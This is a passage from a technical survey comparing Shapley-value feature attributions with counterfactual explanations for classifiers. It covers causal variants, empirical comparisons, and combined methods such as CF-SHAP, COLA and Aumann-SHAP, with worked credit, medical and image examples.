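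Causal Shapley values still don't show how much income must change. The causal game does contain the relevant number, v(income) = −3, which means that the applicant's low income and its effect on savings account for the whole shortfall. Raising income by 2 would remove the shortfall. The Shapley value averages this −3 with the −2 that income adds when savings are already in place, and the result, −2.5, matches neither.

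The causal version also does not solve the problem of features at their reference value. Another applicant might have an average income and savings of −3, perhaps after a large medical bill. Setting income to its average does not change the model's average output, so all the causal attribution goes to savings, giving (0, −3). Yet raising income by 2 would still raise savings by 1 and secure the loan.

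In *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025) attribute the real outcome instead of the model's output. They define the value of a set of features as the expected outcome after setting those features by intervention, so any feature that doesn't directly or indirectly cause the outcome gets an attribution of zero. In their example of predicting salaries from age, education and seniority, they object that interventional SHAP ignores the effect of education on seniority, and that conditional SHAP lets a degree change a person's expected age.

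A feature can affect a model's prediction without affecting the real quantity being predicted. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives an example in which X causes M and M causes Y, and a model predicts X from M and Y. The paper's values for each feature set give causal attributions of about 0.36 to M and 0 to Y, compared with 0.22 and 0.14 under ordinary SHAP. Under the definition of Parafita and colleagues, both features would get zero because changing M or Y has no effect on X. Someone could change M to get a different prediction, but not to change X itself.

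These methods need more information than ordinary SHAP. Parafita and colleagues assume that researchers know which features cause which, and that the data and this causal graph together determine every quantity in the game. They train one causal model to estimate these quantities, up to 2ᵈ of them for d features, and reduce how many must be estimated with an algorithm that is still exponential in the worst case.

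When the causal graph is unknown, *Causal SHAP* (2025) estimates it from the data, which is risky when several graphs fit equally well. In the income example, the data on past applicants would be the same if savings determined income instead. The causal attributions would then be −1 for income and −2 for savings, and raising income by 2 would no longer be enough.

Martin and Haufe (2026) show in *cc-Shapley* that attributions can mislead without causal knowledge. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Their simplified model sets the glucose reading to 85, plus 0.4 times the carbohydrates eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. Under conditional Shapley values, a large breakfast counts as evidence against diabetes because it could also explain a high reading. Martin and Haufe's version measures what a feature reveals about the outcome when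 the other features are set by intervention. Breakfast then gets an attribution of zero, while glucose remains important.

In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) separate the meanings of irrelevance that this example combines. Breakfast is causally irrelevant to diabetes, and it is also statistically irrelevant unless the glucose reading is also known. But a good predictor depends on breakfast because it has to subtract 0.4 times the carbohydrates from the reading.

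A counterfactual that holds glucose fixed could therefore recommend a larger breakfast to lower the predicted risk. If the patient ate 10 more units of carbohydrate, their glucose would rise by 4. The predictor would subtract the same 4, so the prediction would not change.

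## Comparisons on trained models

Most of the models in the proofs so far were simple ones built to make a point, so they show how far the two kinds of explanation can diverge but not how far they usually do. To find out, researchers apply both kinds to the same trained model and inputs. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, by Mothilal and colleagues, was one of the first systematic comparisons. It found that changing a highly ranked feature often fails to flip the decision, and that holding it fixed rarely prevents a flip.

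### Testing the highest-ranked features

Mothilal and colleagues compared two attribution methods, SHAP and LIME, with two programs that search for counterfactuals, WachterCF and DiCE. WachterCF is their implementation of Wachter and colleagues' search formula, and they restarted it from random points to obtain several counterfactuals. DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations) searches for several at once and favors sets whose members differ from one another.

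The comparison used 200 random test inputs from each of three datasets. Adult-Income, from the 1994 US census, has 8 features for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000. LendingClub has 8 features for predicting whether a borrower will repay, and German-Credit has 20 for predicting whether a borrower is a good credit risk.

To measure necessity, they let a program change only one feature and asked it for n different counterfactuals for each input, where n ranges from 1 to 8. With N inputs,

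$$\text{necessity}=\frac{\text{distinct counterfactuals found by changing only the feature}}{n\times N}$$

The name refers to the original decision. If changing someone's income flips the decision, their original income was necessary for it.

Sufficiency compares two searches, one in which every feature can change and one in which the feature of interest keeps its original value:

$$\text{sufficiency}=\text{success rate with all features free}-\text{success rate with the feature fixed}$$

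Suppose a program finds every counterfactual it needs when all features can change. Income then has a sufficiency of 1 if the program finds none with income held fixed, and 0 if fixing income makes no difference. The main experiments tested each of the three highest-ranked features separately, and additional experiments tested them together.

On German-Credit, none of the top three features had a necessity above 50%, and many were below 30%. The other 17 features together reached almost 100%. Adult-Income showed a similar but smaller gap. On LendingClub, the top feature had a much higher necessity. It was usually the loan grade, which the company assigns using credit scores and other borrower information. LIME ranked the grade first for 98% of inputs and SHAP for 73%. When DiCE had to find only one counterfactual, changing LIME's top feature nearly always flipped the decision. When it had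 to find more than four, the five features outside the top three had a higher necessity.

This comparison favours the lower-ranked features, because a search over 17 features has far more options than a search over one. Requiring several different counterfactuals adds to that advantage. The loan grade has seven levels, so changing it alone can produce at most six counterfactuals, and its necessity cannot exceed 75% when the program has to find eight. Comparing each top feature with a single low-ranked feature would be fairer. Within the top three, higher-ranked features generally had higher necessity, except for LIME's second feature on Adult-Income, which was usually education. Letting the top three change together raised necessity, but not to 100% when the program had to find more than one counterfactual.

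Sufficiency was close to zero on Adult-Income and German-Credit. On LendingClub, it stayed below 20% with DiCE even for the top feature. Low values are unsurprising for single features because, by the hitting-set duality, one feature can guarantee a decision only if it belongs to every minimal change, which is unlikely when a model has 20 features. Sufficiency also remained low when Mothilal and colleagues fixed all three top features at once, which is more informative. WachterCF gave higher values on LendingClub, but mainly because its random restarts often failed to find enough different counterfactuals. The measure treats a failed search as evidence of sufficiency, even if counterfactuals exist.

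### Comparing the importance scores

Mothilal and colleagues also scored each feature's importance by how often each program's counterfactuals changed it. A small model in their appendix shows how these scores can differ from SHAP's. The model outputs 1 if 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Both features lie between 0 and 1, and the input to explain is (1, 1).

| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
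| LIME | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| SHAP, median as reference point | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| SHAP, training data as reference set | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| Change frequency, DiCE | 0.975 | 0.967 |
| Change frequency, WachterCF | 1.0 | 0.975 |

Lowering either x₁ by 0.12 or x₂ by 0.51 flips the output. But both programs change both features almost every time, which makes the features look equally important.

SHAP's attribution of zero to x₂ is no more reliable. The median of each feature is about 0.5. With x₁ at 1 and x₂ at 0.5, the score is exactly 0.5, so x₁ alone keeps the output at 1 and gets all the credit. If the median of x₂ were 0.49, the score would be 0.499. Neither feature would then be enough alone, and each would get ½. Importance weights can also mislead when the feature with the largest share of the score has no effect on the decision, as in the earlier example from Fernández-Loría and colleagues.

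Mothilal and colleagues averaged each feature's score over the 200 inputs, ignoring the signs of LIME and SHAP values, and calculated Pearson correlations between the averages. All the methods agreed well on LendingClub, where they gave the loan grade a high score. On Adult-Income, change frequency agreed less with SHAP and LIME as the number of counterfactuals grew, because the programs changed more of the lower-ranked features.

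Agreement was worst on German-Credit. The correlation between DiCE's change frequencies and the scores from LIME or SHAP was below 0.25 however many counterfactuals were generated, and sometimes negative. For 98% of inputs, DiCE's top two features were the number of credits an applicant already held and the number of people they had to support, which ranked 13th and 18th under LIME. WachterCF's top feature was the credit amount, which ranked 16th under LIME.

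It seems unlikely that the same two minor features mattered most for nearly every applicant, so DiCE's ranking probably depends more on how it searches than on the model. On German-Credit, DiCE and WachterCF also agreed less with each other than WachterCF did with LIME and SHAP. Using only DiCE would therefore have shown a much wider gap between attributions and counterfactuals than using only WachterCF.

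The SHAP results also depend on the choice of reference point. To save time, Mothilal and colleagues used a single reference point, the median of each feature, so any feature at its median value gets an attribution of zero. They acknowledge that this choice may have weakened SHAP.

The averages also hide disagreement about individuals. LIME and SHAP correlated strongly on Adult-Income, but their rankings of most features differed significantly at the individual level. LIME consistently ranked marital status and sex higher, while SHAP tended to rank work class, race and occupation higher.

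Mothilal and colleagues also compared LIME and SHAP on a larger model, a neural network that predicts whether a hospital will admit an emergency patient. It uses 13 features recorded at triage, 9 demographic features and 200 yes-or-no features for the patient's complaints. On this model, LIME and SHAP no longer agreed even on average. Their correlation was almost zero, partly because SHAP gave most of the complaints scores near zero. The strong correlations on smaller datasets were therefore poor evidence that either method was correct. Both methods alter inputs and record how the output changes, so they can agree simply because they share an approach.

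LIME's ranking also did badly on necessity here. Changing its third-ranked feature produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as changing its first or second. In about 26% of cases, the third feature was the Emergency Severity Index, the triage nurse's rating of urgency. DiCE ranked this index among its ten most important features for more than 60% of patients.

An auditor could reach opposite conclusions about fairness from these scores. LIME gave more weight to the patient's complaints than to demographic features, which would suggest that the model mostly ignores characteristics such as race. SHAP and DiCE ranked the demographic features higher. A counterfactual that flips the prediction by changing only a patient's race would show that the model uses race. It would not be enough to find that counterfactuals often change race, because they can include changes that play no part in flipping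 the prediction.

### What happens when unused changes are removed

In 2023 experiments, Albini and colleagues measured how much unused changes distort the scores. They tested each modification in the equivalence theorem separately to see which ones alter the feature rankings. They trained XGBoost models, which combine many decision trees, on three datasets: Lending Club (20 features), Adult (12 features) and HELOC, a set of applications for home equity credit (23 features). For each of 1,000 inputs, they used as counterfactuals the 100 nearest neighbours with the opposite decision from a sample of 10,000 people in the training data.

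The rankings were compared using Kendall's rank correlation, the share of feature pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1, and unrelated rankings score about 0.

| Modification | Correlation between rankings before and after |
|---|---|
| Normalise the change frequencies | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Replace the score with the decision in CF-SHAP | 0.89 |
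| The same, with minimal counterfactuals | 0.94 to 0.97 |
| Make the counterfactuals minimal, SHAP-based scores | 0.43 to 0.84 |
| Make the counterfactuals minimal, frequency scores | 0.03 to 0.77 |

Normalising has little effect because it only changes the weight of each counterfactual. If every counterfactual changed the same number of features, the ranking would stay the same. If there are no ties, even a correlation of 0.97 means that the two rankings order 98.5% of feature pairs the same way.

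Minimality matters much more because these counterfactuals are real people, who usually differ from the applicant in most numerical features. Change frequency counts each of these differences in full. Many features then have frequencies close to 1, so small differences in frequency determine the ranking. After a program removes the unnecessary changes, the new ranking can be almost unrelated to the old one (correlation 0.03).

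SHAP-based scores change less because they are already zero for a feature whose value has no effect on the output. They still change considerably because making the counterfactuals minimal changes the reference points.

Computing Shapley values for the decision instead of the score makes less difference when the counterfactuals are minimal. Restoring any changed feature of a minimal counterfactual pushes the score back over the threshold, so each of those features substantially affects both the score and the decision. With ordinary neighbours, a feature can shift the score without affecting the decision, and its two Shapley values then differ.

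Albini and colleagues then tested whether the rankings were useful. Their necessity measure allows the top k features to change together, and their sufficiency measure holds all of them fixed. They also altered each input's top-ranked features in the direction indicated by its counterfactuals. They measured how plausible the altered input was by its distance from its five nearest neighbours, and recorded how often it was more plausible than one altered in the same way using ordinary SHAP. They also compared the size of the changes.

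The SHAP-based methods all performed similarly. They differed most in plausibility on Lending Club, and Albini and colleagues connect this difference to the fact that minimal counterfactuals tend to be less realistic. Frequency scores performed very differently depending on whether the counterfactuals were minimal, so Albini and colleagues warn against using frequency scores from non-minimal counterfactuals to find the features a model uses.

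These results also show that rankings can differ without one being more useful than the other. Minimality lowered the correlation between SHAP-based rankings to as little as 0.43 but hardly changed necessity and sufficiency. If several sets of features can flip a decision, two rankings can put different sets first and both pass the same test.

### Newer scores built from counterfactuals

Two scores from 2025 try to get more information out of counterfactuals than a simple count of changes. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2025), in *CID*, compare successful attempts to flip a decision with failed ones. For each input, DiCE generates 50 altered inputs that flip the decision and 50 that don't. The method then estimates how each feature's values are distributed in the two groups. If p and q are the two distributions, the feature's importance is

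$$d_1(p,q)=1-\frac{\int \min\bigl(p(x),q(x)\bigr)\,dx}{\int \max\bigl(p(x),q(x)\bigr)\,dx}$$

The score is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. A feature whose values vary widely in both groups therefore scores low, even if it changes in every counterfactual. However, because the method scores each feature separately, it can miss joint effects. For example, if a decision flips only when exactly one of two yes-or-no features changes, each feature may have the same distribution among the successes as among the failures.

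Conti and colleagues measured agreement between two methods as the share of their top four features that they had in common. They used a logistic regression on a diabetes dataset and a random forest on a heart disease dataset.

| Methods compared | Diabetes | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP and LIME | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| SHAP and DiCE change frequency | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| SHAP and CID | 0.57 | 0.33 |
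| DiCE change frequency and CID | 0.46 | 0.35 |

These overlaps show less agreement than they seem to. The usual version of the diabetes data has eight features, so two random sets of four would share half their members on average, only slightly less than CID's overlap of 0.57 with SHAP. CID also has little overlap with DiCE's change frequencies, although both use the same program to generate counterfactuals. How counterfactuals are turned into scores can therefore matter as much as the program that finds them. CID's scores also varied more than DiCE's when Conti and colleagues repeated the calculation 100 times for the same person.

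Conti and colleagues take the low overlap as a sign that CID offers a complementary view, but a method that ranked features poorly would also disagree with the others. They therefore ran a separate test, replacing features with their average values in order of importance and recording how far the predicted probability of the original outcome fell. A larger fall suggests a better ranking. On the diabetes data, CID scored 0.54, while SHAP and LIME each scored 0.13. On the heart data, CID scored 1.80, LIME 1.82, and SHAP 1.37.

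The heart values go above 1, but the published formula averages differences between probabilities, so its results cannot exceed 1. The values are probably sums, which would leave the order of the methods unchanged. Conti and colleagues acknowledge that replacing features with averages may bias the results. The test measures changes in the predicted probability, so it doesn't show which ranking is best for flipping a decision.

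Keshtmand, Nzoyem and Clark (2025), in *FLEX*, also use change frequency but calculate it for one input, for a group of similar inputs and for a whole dataset. They apply it to random forests that predict the severity of traffic accidents in Addis Ababa and the outcome of loan applications. For the dataset-wide scores, they use DiCE to generate ten counterfactuals for each of 200 inputs with an unwanted outcome.

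Keshtmand and colleagues report that FLEX's rankings correlate with SHAP's but give no coefficient. The Spearman correlation, which compares the positions of features in two rankings, is about 0.77 for accidents and 0.75 for loans when calculated from their published rankings. The loan figure depends heavily on credit score, loan term and loan amount, which are the top three features in both rankings. Among the other eight features, the correlation is about 0.33. For example, income ranks fourth under SHAP and seventh under FLEX.

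Individual cases can also differ widely even when the methods agree across the whole dataset. For accidents, driving experience has the highest change frequency, 0.34, but with a standard deviation of 0.24 across accidents. Keshtmand and colleagues therefore examined small groups of similar accidents. The Pearson correlation between a group's change frequencies and those for the whole dataset was 0.35 for drivers with more than ten years' experience and 0.50 for drivers with less than a year's. Each group contained only five accidents, so these correlations are rough.

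The counterfactuals for the experienced drivers also show that counting how often a feature changes is a poor guide to the direction of its effect. All five drivers had more than ten years' experience, but only 58% of their counterfactuals kept that value. In the rest, the driver had less experience and the model predicted a less severe accident. Keshtmand and colleagues suggest overconfidence as a possible reason but call for more work with experts. Someone who saw only how often experience changed would probably assume that more experience made accidents less severe.

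FLEX can also count a change only if it exceeds a chosen fraction of the feature's range. Raising this threshold showed that counterfactuals often changed the credit score, but not always by much. However, a high threshold can exclude the features to which the model is most sensitive. In the earlier loan example, feature a needed only a quarter of the change that b did. With a threshold between those two distances, FLEX would count changes in b and ignore those in a.

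Constraints on the counterfactual search also affect the ranking. Keshtmand and colleagues prevented DiCE from changing features such as age and sex in the accident data. This makes sense for recourse, but those features then have a change frequency of zero no matter how much the model relies on them.

### Different models with the same decisions

Each of these comparisons uses explanations of a single model. Suppose that income and savings, measured on the same scale, were equal for every past applicant. One lender's model approves people whose income is at least zero, and another's approves people whose savings are at least zero. These models make the same decision for every past applicant. When the first model refuses an applicant, SHAP attributes the decision entirely to income, and the sparsest counterfactual raises income. With the second model, savings takes the place of income in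 both explanations. The two kinds of explanation agree within each model, but both change with the lender's choice of model.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) measured how often two models that make the same prediction differ in their SHAP attributions. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets, the Spearman correlation between the two models' SHAP rankings was below 0.5. Models of the same type, such as two tree-based models, usually had much more similar rankings than a tree-based model and a linear one.

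The difference between model types comes partly from interactions between features. In a linear model, a feature's attribution doesn't depend on the values of the other features. A tree-based model can learn that experience matters more for people with more education, so its attribution to experience will depend on education. Thackshanaramana argues that if the real relationship contains such interactions, models of the same type and models of different types will still differ in how much they agree, even with more data.

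Two models can make the same decisions and still have different SHAP values. Both might refuse an applicant but give them different scores, and SHAP normally explains the score. Models that agree on every real applicant can also differ on the mixed inputs that SHAP creates. If two models gave the same score to every possible input, their SHAP values for the same reference set would be identical. The disagreements therefore reflect differences between the models that their decisions don't reveal.

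Thackshanaramana leaves the effect on recourse to future work, but counterfactuals also depend on the model. If a lender switches to an equally accurate model, the new model may still reject an applicant who has followed the old model's counterfactual.

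## Tests of methods that combine the two

Researchers can also use one kind of explanation to build the other. CF-SHAP is a version of SHAP that uses counterfactuals, drawn from people who received a different decision, as its reference set. COLA uses Shapley values to remove unnecessary changes from counterfactuals. Aumann-SHAP divides the effect of a finished counterfactual among the features it changes. The methods' own developers produced all the test results below, so the choice of measure and comparison method matters a lot.

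### CF-SHAP and the cost of following its advice

The paper that introduced CF-SHAP, which Albini and colleagues last revised in 2022, tests whether an attribution can help a refused applicant decide what to change. The method has four steps:

1. Find the 100 people most similar to the applicant among those to whom the model gives the opposite decision.
2. Compute SHAP values with these 100 neighbours as the reference set.
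3. Give each feature a sign that shows whether the neighbours' average is above or below the applicant's value.
4. Rank the features by their SHAP values and read the signs as directions of change.

Because the sign depends on an average, a few unusual neighbours can reverse it. Suppose an applicant has 5 recently opened accounts, nine of the ten counterfactuals have 4, and the tenth has 20. The counterfactuals average 5.6 accounts, so the sign indicates that the applicant should open more, although nine of the ten approved people have fewer.

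Albini and colleagues score the resulting advice with a measure they call counterfactual-ability. They assume that the applicant changes only the highest-ranked features, each in the direction its sign indicates, until the decision flips. An attribution scores better when approval requires a smaller change.

The earlier loan example, with its risk score of 4a + b, shows why the reference set affects this measure. SHAP with the average applicant as its reference point ranks b first, and b would have to fall by 3. CF-SHAP with the counterfactual (−0.75, 5) ranks a first, and a would have to fall by only 0.75. If changing either feature by one unit takes the same effort, following CF-SHAP takes a quarter of the effort.

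Albini and colleagues tested CF-SHAP on tree-based models for three public datasets and concluded that it outperformed SHAP with other reference sets. However, it didn't consistently outperform the most similar alternative, which draws its reference set from people who received the opposite decision, whether or not they are close to the applicant. When only one feature could change, CF-SHAP with 100 neighbours did worse than this alternative on the two credit datasets, HELOC and Lending Club.

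One possible reason is that an applicant's nearest approved neighbours often differ from them slightly in many features. The attribution then reflects many small changes, none of which may be enough for approval alone. People chosen without regard to similarity usually differ more from the applicant, so comparing the applicant with them may be better for finding one feature with a large effect. This would matter to a borrower who can realistically change only one thing.

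CF-SHAP also had an advantage because it set the direction of change for each feature separately for each applicant, whereas the other methods used one direction per feature for the whole dataset, based on a correlation. For the lender that refuses medium-sized loans, a single direction for loan size must be wrong for either the £8,000 applicant or the £12,000 applicant, however good the ranking is. Giving every method the same individual directions would separate the effect of the reference set from the effect of the directions.

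The measure also suits CF-SHAP, since it favors small changes that cross the decision threshold and CF-SHAP's reference points are nearby people on the other side. This doesn't guarantee that CF-SHAP will do well, as the results for one changed feature show. But if the only aim is a small change to a few features, a program can search for the smallest one directly, and no attribution can lead to a smaller one. A high counterfactual-ability score shows that a ranking is compatible with good advice, but not that an applicant needs the ranking as well as the counterfactual.

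### COLA and the removal of unnecessary changes

Albini and colleagues cite several earlier methods that use SHAP values to search for counterfactuals. In the simplest form, a program ranks the features by SHAP value and replaces them one at a time with reference values until the decision flips. For a linear model with one reference point, this order needs the fewest replacements, because each replacement lowers the score by exactly that feature's attribution.

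The search is limited because it can only change a feature to its reference value. In the loan example, it would lower b from 5 to 0 and miss the smaller change in a, because a is already at its reference value.

COLA takes the new values from counterfactuals that another program has already found, and then looks for changes it can drop. It works with any such program, including programs that produce one set of counterfactuals for a whole group without specifying which counterfactual belongs to which person. Its steps are:

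1. Generate counterfactuals for a group of applicants.
2. Match the applicants to the counterfactuals by optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to turn one collection of points into another.
3. Compute each applicant's Shapley values, using the matched counterfactuals as reference points.
4. Make the changes with the largest attributions first, and stop when they have the intended effect.

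With n applicants and m counterfactuals, the matching in the second step minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}p_{ij}\,d\bigl(x^{(i)},x'^{(j)}\bigr)$$

Here d is the distance between an applicant and a counterfactual, and pᵢⱼ is the weight of the match between them. The weights cannot be negative. They add up to 1/n for each applicant and 1/m for each counterfactual, so every point counts equally. An applicant can be matched to several counterfactuals, in which case the Shapley calculation uses the weights to average over them:

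$$v_i(S)=n\sum_{j=1}^{m}p_{ij}\,f\bigl(x^{(i)}_S,\;x'^{(j)}_{\bar S}\bigr)$$

This is the CF-SHAP game with weighted reference points. If all the weights are equal, every applicant is compared with every counterfactual.

A second refused applicant in the loan example shows what the matching adds. The first applicant is (0, 5) and the second is (1, 1), so both score 5. Suppose a program returns the counterfactuals (0, 2) and (0.25, 1), which both score 2.

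| First applicant matched with | Second applicant matched with | Total distance | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | (0.25, 1) | 3.75 | 2 |
| (0.25, 1) | (0, 2) | 6.25 | 4 |

Optimal transport chooses the first matching, in which each applicant changes one feature. Shapley values could also have repaired the second matching. There, the first applicant's a rises by 0.25, which adds 1 to the risk score, and their b falls by 4, which subtracts 4. Dropping the increase in a leaves the applicant at (0, 1), which the lender approves. Dropping the second applicant's harmful change likewise leaves only a reduction in a. Both applicants would then change one feature, but by 4 and 1 instead of the 3 and 0.75 in the first matching. Attributions can therefore identify which changes to drop, but good matching keeps the changes smaller.

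COLA's developers found that relying on the original pairing of applicants with counterfactuals can mislead, even when the program that generated the counterfactuals recorded that pairing. The example suggests why. If the program had produced (0.25, 1) for the first applicant and (0, 2) for the second, keeping those pairs would have meant starting from the worse matching.

COLA's developers tested it on four datasets with twelve models and five programs for generating counterfactuals. They report that it achieved the same effects with 26% to 45% of the original changes, so a counterfactual that changed 20 features would need to change only about five to nine.

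How many changes COLA can remove depends on how many unnecessary ones the original counterfactuals contain. If an applicant has one matched counterfactual and it is already minimal, COLA can't remove any. Counterfactuals taken from other people's data contain many more unnecessary changes, as the 2023 experiments on minimality showed. A large reduction is therefore evidence both that the program generating the counterfactuals makes many unnecessary changes and that COLA can find them.

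The Shapley calculation should also be compared with simpler ways of shortening a counterfactual. If a counterfactual changes 20 features, restoring them one at a time in a single pass takes only 20 model queries but may miss the shortest list of changes. Checking every subset finds the shortest list but takes more than a million queries. A Shapley ranking is useful if it gets close to the shortest list with a number of queries between these two.

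When the ranking explains the score, it can still put an unnecessary change first, as in the example from Fernández-Loría and colleagues. If the intended effect is a certain average score for a group, COLA could also reach it while some applicants are still refused. Someone using COLA for recourse should therefore check each shortened counterfactual individually to see whether it is valid and still describes a plausible person.

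### Dividing the effect of one counterfactual

Even a short counterfactual may not show which change affects the prediction most. *Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values* (2023) describes the equal treatment of all changes as a major drawback and proposes two ways to measure each change's importance. One is a fast, greedy method that follows a sequence of changes as the model's score rises. The other, CounterShapley, calculates Shapley values between the original input and its counterfactual.

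A greedy method and Shapley values can rank the same changes in opposite orders. Suppose the greedy method credits each step with the increase it produces. For Ana and Ben, the employees in the first example, it would add Ben first, for 20, and then Ana, for 30. Their Shapley values were 30 for Ben and 20 for Ana, because Shapley values average over both possible sequences, while the greedy method follows only one sensible sequence.

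For a single counterfactual, CounterShapley and CF-SHAP also give the same numbers with opposite signs. CounterShapley starts from the applicant and adds the changes, while CF-SHAP starts from the counterfactual and restores the original values, so their games are duals apart from the sign.

*Aumann-SHAP* objects that the Shapley value splits any joint effect of two changes equally, like Ana and Ben's extra 20. The Shapley value does this because it considers each change only as made or not made. Aumann-SHAP also examines changes that are partly made.

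Suppose a score contains the term a²b, and a counterfactual raises both features from 0 to 1. Changing either feature alone leaves the term at 0, and changing both raises it to 1, so equal splitting gives each feature ½. But moving a halfway while b is at 1 raises the term to ¼, whereas moving b halfway while a is at 1 raises it to ½.

Aumann-SHAP takes these differences into account as follows:

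1. Divide each feature's move into m equal steps.
2. Treat every step as a separate player.
3. Give each set of steps the value of the joint effect at the point those steps reach, excluding whatever smaller groups of features would achieve there without the others.
4. Compute the steps' Shapley values and add them up for each feature.

For a²b, the result has a simple formula. When one of b's steps arrives, the number k of a's steps already taken is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to m. The step then raises the term by (k/m)² × 1/m. Since b takes m such steps, its expected share is

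$$\frac{1}{m+1}\sum_{k=0}^{m}\left(\frac{k}{m}\right)^2=\frac{2m+1}{6m}$$

and a receives the rest.

| Steps per feature | Share of a | Share of b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.583 | 0.417 |
| 10 | 0.650 | 0.350 |
| 50 | 0.663 | 0.337 |
| Limit | 0.667 | 0.333 |

With one step per feature, the method is the ordinary Shapley value. With many steps, random orders tend to advance both features at about the same rate, so the calculation approaches a straight path from the original input to the counterfactual. Each feature then gets credit for the slope of the score in its own direction:

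$$\int_0^1 2\tau\cdot\tau\,d\tau=\tfrac23\quad\text{for }a,\qquad\int_0^1\tau^2\,d\tau=\tfrac13\quad\text{for }b$$

This limit is the Aumann–Shapley value, which Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley developed for games with infinitely many small players. *Integrated Gradients* applies the same rule to a model's inputs. For a smooth model, a feature's Aumann-SHAP shares therefore add up in the limit to its Integrated Gradients attribution, with the original input as the reference point.

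The *Aumann-SHAP* paper reports that the shares reach 0.667 and 0.333 at 50 steps, slightly closer to the limit than the formula allows. More importantly, it treats the limit as the ground truth and calls equal splitting's difference from it, about 0.167, a permanent bias. But the limit is the method's own target, so this test shows that the calculation converges, not that ⅔ and ⅓ are the correct shares.

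The shares also depend on how the data record a feature. Suppose a is the side of a square plot of land. A model that used the area A = a² instead would contain the term Ab and make the same predictions. Both A and b still go from 0 to 1, but Aumann-SHAP gives each ½. Equal splitting gives ½ in both versions. Someone who prefers ⅔ and ⅓ therefore needs a reason to measure partial changes by side length instead of area.

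The paper's motivating example is a loan applicant with no checking account and a poor credit history. The paper argues that if improving the credit history helps only after the applicant opens an account, the account deserves more credit for making the joint effect possible. The method doesn't always reward a feature for this. Suppose the credit history has no effect until the account feature has completed a fraction s of its move, after which the joint effect is proportional to the improvement in credit history. In the limit, the account's share of the credit is s, so it gets 80% if the threshold comes late (s = 0.8) but only 20% if it comes early (s = 0.2), although it makes the joint effect possible in both cases.

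The value of a set of steps depends only on how many steps each feature has taken, so the program can save computation by grouping all the sets that reach the same point. For four features with five steps each, the paper's formulas give about 5,000 basic operations instead of about 21 million. The number of operations still rises exponentially with the number of interacting features. The paper describes exact calculation as practical for up to about six interacting features and uses random sampling for larger groups.

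### Tests of Aumann-SHAP

One test uses the German Credit data, which covers 1,000 applicants and 27 features. An applicant's score is the lowest of the approval probabilities from three models, and one refused applicant has a score of 0.144. A search in widening spheres around this applicant finds a counterfactual that changes four features and raises the score by 0.657, to just above the target of 0.8. The paper divides this increase among the features in three ways. One of these, equal surplus, gives each feature what it contributes alone plus an equal share of the remainder.

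| Changed feature | Equal splitting | Aumann-SHAP, five steps | Equal surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking account | 0.333 | 0.439 | 0.301 |
| Credit history | 0.177 | 0.093 | 0.131 |
| Loans elsewhere | 0.130 | 0.113 | 0.158 |
| Housing | 0.017 | 0.012 | 0.067 |

All three rank the checking account first but differ on which feature comes second. Much of the shift comes from the joint effect of the checking account and credit history, which is 0.132. Equal splitting gives each feature 0.066, while Aumann-SHAP gives 0.114 to the checking account and 0.018 to credit history.

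These two features probably have no meaningful intermediate values. For a categorical feature, the paper says it replaces the score at an intermediate point with a weighted average of the scores at the two ends. If both features in a pair are handled this way, their joint effect grows in proportion to the product of the two fractions moved. That product is symmetric in the two features, so Aumann-SHAP would split the effect equally with any number of steps. The unequal split must therefore depend on scoring at least one of the features at values between the original and the counterfactual, which no one could have if that feature is whether someone has a checking account.

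The paper compares rankings for 138 refused applicants whose counterfactuals changed 2.5 features on average. Aumann-SHAP and equal splitting ranked the changes differently for 17 of them, or 12.3%. This percentage only measures disagreement and can't show which ranking is better, although the paper calls it a measure of faithfulness. For the applicant in the table, the choice of counterfactual affected the ranking more than the choice of rule did. The checking account ranked first in the counterfactuals from two search programs, and a different feature ranked first in a third program's, whichever rule divided the increase.

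The paper also suggests that the ranking shows which change a client should make first, but neither rule guarantees this. In the a²b example, a gets two thirds of the credit, but changing a alone has no effect. If the counterfactual is minimal, the decision flips only after the client makes every change, so the order affects only the intermediate scores.

A medical example compares a patient whom the model predicts to be free of heart disease with a counterfactual predicted to have it. In the counterfactual, cholesterol rises from 240 to 258, maximum heart rate falls from 171 to 157, and a measurement from an exercise test rises from 0.9 to 2.6. The joint effect of all three changes on the score is 0.0103. Equal splitting gives each feature 0.0034, while Aumann-SHAP gives cholesterol −0.0044 and the other two 0.0069 and 0.0077. From this example, the paper makes a stronger claim, that equal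 splitting gets the sign for cholesterol wrong and that this error could misdirect treatment.

The negative share means that cholesterol's steps, on average, reduce the joint effect as the three features move together. But the joint effect is zero by definition if any of the three stays at its original value. Cholesterol is therefore necessary for the effect it appears to reduce, and a positive share is a defensible way to express that. The 0.0103 is a very small part of the score and excludes what cholesterol contributes alone or in a pair, so cholesterol's total attribution could have either sign. One pair of records is enough to illustrate how the rules differ, but not to support advice about treatment.

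The image test has a clearer measure of success. A neural network that recognises handwritten digits with 99.7% accuracy receives an image of a 1, and the counterfactual is an image of a 7. The two images differ noticeably in 109 pixels. Each method ranks these pixels, and a program copies them from the 7 into the 1 in that order. With a better ranking, the network should classify the image as a 7 after fewer edits. The last column shows the network's average probability for a 7 over the whole sequence, calculated as an area under the curve.

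| Ranking method | Edits to reach 50% | Edits to reach 90% | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann-SHAP | 4 | 6 | 0.893 |
| Equal splitting | 5 | 6 | 0.892 |
| Equal surplus | 5 | 7 | 0.876 |
| Size of the pixel's change | 14 | 21 | 0.582 |

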